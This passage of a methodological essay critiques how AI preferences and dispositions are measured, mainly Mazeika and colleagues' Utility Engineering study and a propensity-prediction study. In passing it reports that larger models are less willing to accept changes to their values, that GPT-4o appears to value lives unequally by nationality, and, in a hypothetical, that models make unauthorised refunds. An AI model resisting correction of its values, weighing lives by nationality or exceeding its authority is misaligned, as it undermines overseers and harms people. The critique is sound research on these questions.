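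Romero-Alvarado and colleagues instead tested prediction, by training a statistical predictor to forecast whether a model would handle each of 360 questions correctly. Half of the questions had no answer in the accompanying text. They measured accuracy as the chance that the predictor rated a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. With 18 ratings of capability demands, it scored about 0.68 on average, and adding ratings for the tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge raised this by nearly 0.02. In a second test with six existing benchmarks, propensity ratings added 0.019 when the predictor was tested on a benchmark it had not trained on. When it had trained on questions from the same benchmarks, they added only 0.0015, which could easily be due to chance.

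The improvement is useful but provides almost no evidence about the spacing of the ratings, because the predictor only split them at thresholds. The added ratings also described the questions, not the propensities estimated for the models, so a better forecast doesn't establish that those estimates carry over from one task to another.

### Utilities from pairwise choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, make a bolder claim, that large language models have coherent value systems, and that these become more coherent as models grow. They represent a model's preferences by a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. The procedure has four steps:

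1. Write 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%".
2. Show a model two outcomes, ask which state of the world it would prefer, and allow only "A" or "B" as an answer. Repeat the question, usually ten times, in both orders.
3. Choose the next pairs to compare. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so an algorithm concentrates on outcomes that seem close in utility or have had few comparisons.
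4. Find the utilities that best fit the choices.

The last step uses a model from Thurstone's work on comparisons. Each outcome's utility varies around an average μ with a standard deviation s, and the chance that the model chooses x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(sx² + sy²))

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Suppose the denominator, the combined spread, is 1 for every pair. If x is one unit above y, the model should choose x over y 84% of the time. If y is also one unit above z, the model should choose x over z 98% of the time. The 98% prediction depends on the distances between the options, so a different observed rate could count against the formula even if the ranking were perfect.

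Mazeika and colleagues' main accuracy check used only the order of the utilities. They reduced each pair of outcomes to a winner and a loser and counted how often the outcome with the higher average utility won. Cubing every average would preserve the order, so the accuracy would stay the same. Accuracy rose with model size across 23 models. This is evidence that larger models rank outcomes more consistently, but not that the distances between utilities are right.

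They also checked two conditions for a ranking. Completeness requires that, for any two outcomes, the model prefers one or is indifferent between them. As a proxy, they measured how decisively each model chose, and found that larger models were more decisive. This is better evidence of decisiveness than of completeness, because a model that was indifferent between all outcomes would satisfy completeness without being decisive, and a model that had to answer "A" or "B" could not directly show that it had no ranking for a pair.

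Mazeika and colleagues tested transitivity by sampling sets of three outcomes and estimating how often a model's choices formed a cycle, such as choosing x over y, y over z and z over x. The rate fell below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% for random choices. This is strong evidence that these models' choices follow an order, but not necessarily an order of value, since a model that always chose the alphabetically first outcome would also never form a cycle.

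Two other results make such an artificial rule less likely. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers could also predict utilities from activity inside the models, more accurately for larger ones. The models' choices seem to reflect something more general than a habit of choosing between two letters, though neither result shows that it is a quantity.

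### What lotteries could add

Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that preferences between outcomes determine only the order of the outcomes' utilities. But John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that utilities exist on an interval scale if preferences between lotteries meet certain conditions. These include completeness, transitivity and a requirement that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery does not change which one is preferred. The utility of a lottery is then the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

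Suppose a model prefers an apartment to a horse and a horse to a kayak. We can give the kayak a utility of 0 and the apartment 1. If the model is indifferent between a horse and a 30% chance of the apartment (with a kayak otherwise), the horse has a utility of 0.3. Now suppose the model is also indifferent between a bicycle and a 50% chance of the horse (with a kayak otherwise). The bicycle must then have a utility of 0.15, so the model should be indifferent between the bicycle and a 15% chance of the apartment (with a kayak otherwise). If it needs a 25% chance instead, its choices don't fit an interval scale, even if it ranks the four prizes consistently.

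Mazeika and colleagues tested lotteries with stated probabilities, such as a 50% chance of $100, and uncertain events whose probabilities the model had to infer, such as an election. They compared the utility fitted to each lottery with the weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. The average gap between the two was smaller for more capable models. This is their most relevant evidence that utility is a quantity, because stretching the utility scale unevenly can change how closely the two values match.

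The error can be small even if a model's preferences are only ordered. Suppose two prizes have utilities of 0.4 and 0.6. If the model's utility for an even chance of the two falls anywhere between them, it will be within 0.1 of the expected value of 0.5. A stronger test would compare the errors with those from simulated models whose preferences are only ordered, and with the errors after rescaling the utilities in various ways. Even if a model clearly passed, the intervals between its utilities would describe how it trades risks. They need not show how much better one outcome is than another, because a dislike of risk also affects the choices.

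Some of the paper's other findings depend on distances too. For example, Mazeika and colleagues report that larger models are less willing to accept large changes to their values, and they measure the size of a change by the difference between two utilities. They also estimate that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They obtain such exchange rates by fitting a curve to the utility of N lives:

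U(N) = a ln N + b

Determining whether GPT-4o would choose one Japanese life over five American ones requires only an ordering of its preferences, and anyone can ask it directly. An exchange rate calculated from the utility curves is less robust. Utilities run from about −3 to 3, and if *a* were 0.2 for both countries, shifting one country's utilities by only 0.46 would change a rate of ten to one into one to one. Even an exact rate of ten to one would not mean that GPT-4o assigns one life ten times the utility of another.

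### Wording and option order

Mazeika and colleagues repeated their procedure with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with typing errors, with different question wordings and option labels, and after long passages of software code. The resulting utilities correlated highly, so the ranking isn't just an accident of one prompt. But many pairs of outcomes could still change order. If utilities were roughly normally distributed and correlated at 0.95 between two wordings, about one pair in ten would do so. These variations also didn't change the meaning of the outcomes. The tendency to agree with opposite statements in personality tests is a good reason to also test opposite descriptions of the same outcome, for example as lives saved and as deaths.

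The order of the options has a clearer effect. In close comparisons, GPT-4o tended to choose "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to choose "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as expressing indifference. They found that averaging over both orders, which turns such answers into an even split, made the fitted utilities more accurate for many models. But averaging would also help if the models had a bias toward one letter that overrode weak preferences.

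They illustrate their interpretation with a choice between a car and money. When the money was $3,000, GPT-4o chose "A" whichever order the options appeared in, but it consistently took the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. These answers fit indifference at $3,000, but they don't rule out a gap in the ranking. If GPT-4o values the car at exactly $3,000, it should take $3,100 over the car and the car over $2,900. If it instead chose "A" in both orders at every amount from $2,000 to $5,000, it would presumably still prefer $5,000 to $2,000, yet rank neither amount above or below the car. The outcomes would then form a partial order, and no single utility for the car could represent these choices.

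Averaging also hides order effects that matter to users. Someone who asks GPT-4o to choose between the car and $3,000 has to list one first, and which one comes first may decide the answer.

### When a disposition score predicts behaviour in deployment

Suppose a retailer wants a model to handle refunds and gives several candidates a test of caution. In trials, models with low, medium and high scores make unauthorised refunds in 12%, 5% and 4% of cases, and the pattern holds for new models. The retailer can reasonably choose a high scorer and expect a rate of about 4%, as long as the system prompt and the mix of customers stay similar. It can also say that the rate falls by seven percentage points from the low to the medium group and by one from the medium to the high group, because rates are quantities.

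Predicting the refunds doesn't show that the first step is a larger increase in caution than the second. An attribute that is only ordered could have predicted them just as well, as with reading scores and exam marks.

The retailer can't assume that caution is a single attribute either. A model might score well because it checks customers' records or because it refuses unusual requests. If fraudsters learn to supply convincing records, checking them will stop helping, but refusing unusual requests will still work. Two models with the same score could then behave very differently, and the retailer could not have told from the old trials which was safer.

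To support a broader claim about caution, the retailer could test the same models, under fixed prompts, on refunds, medical questions and requests to delete files. If the models rank in nearly the same order on every task, the retailer has some evidence of a general disposition that can be ranked. If the order changes from task to task, a separate error rate for each task will be more useful than an overall caution score.
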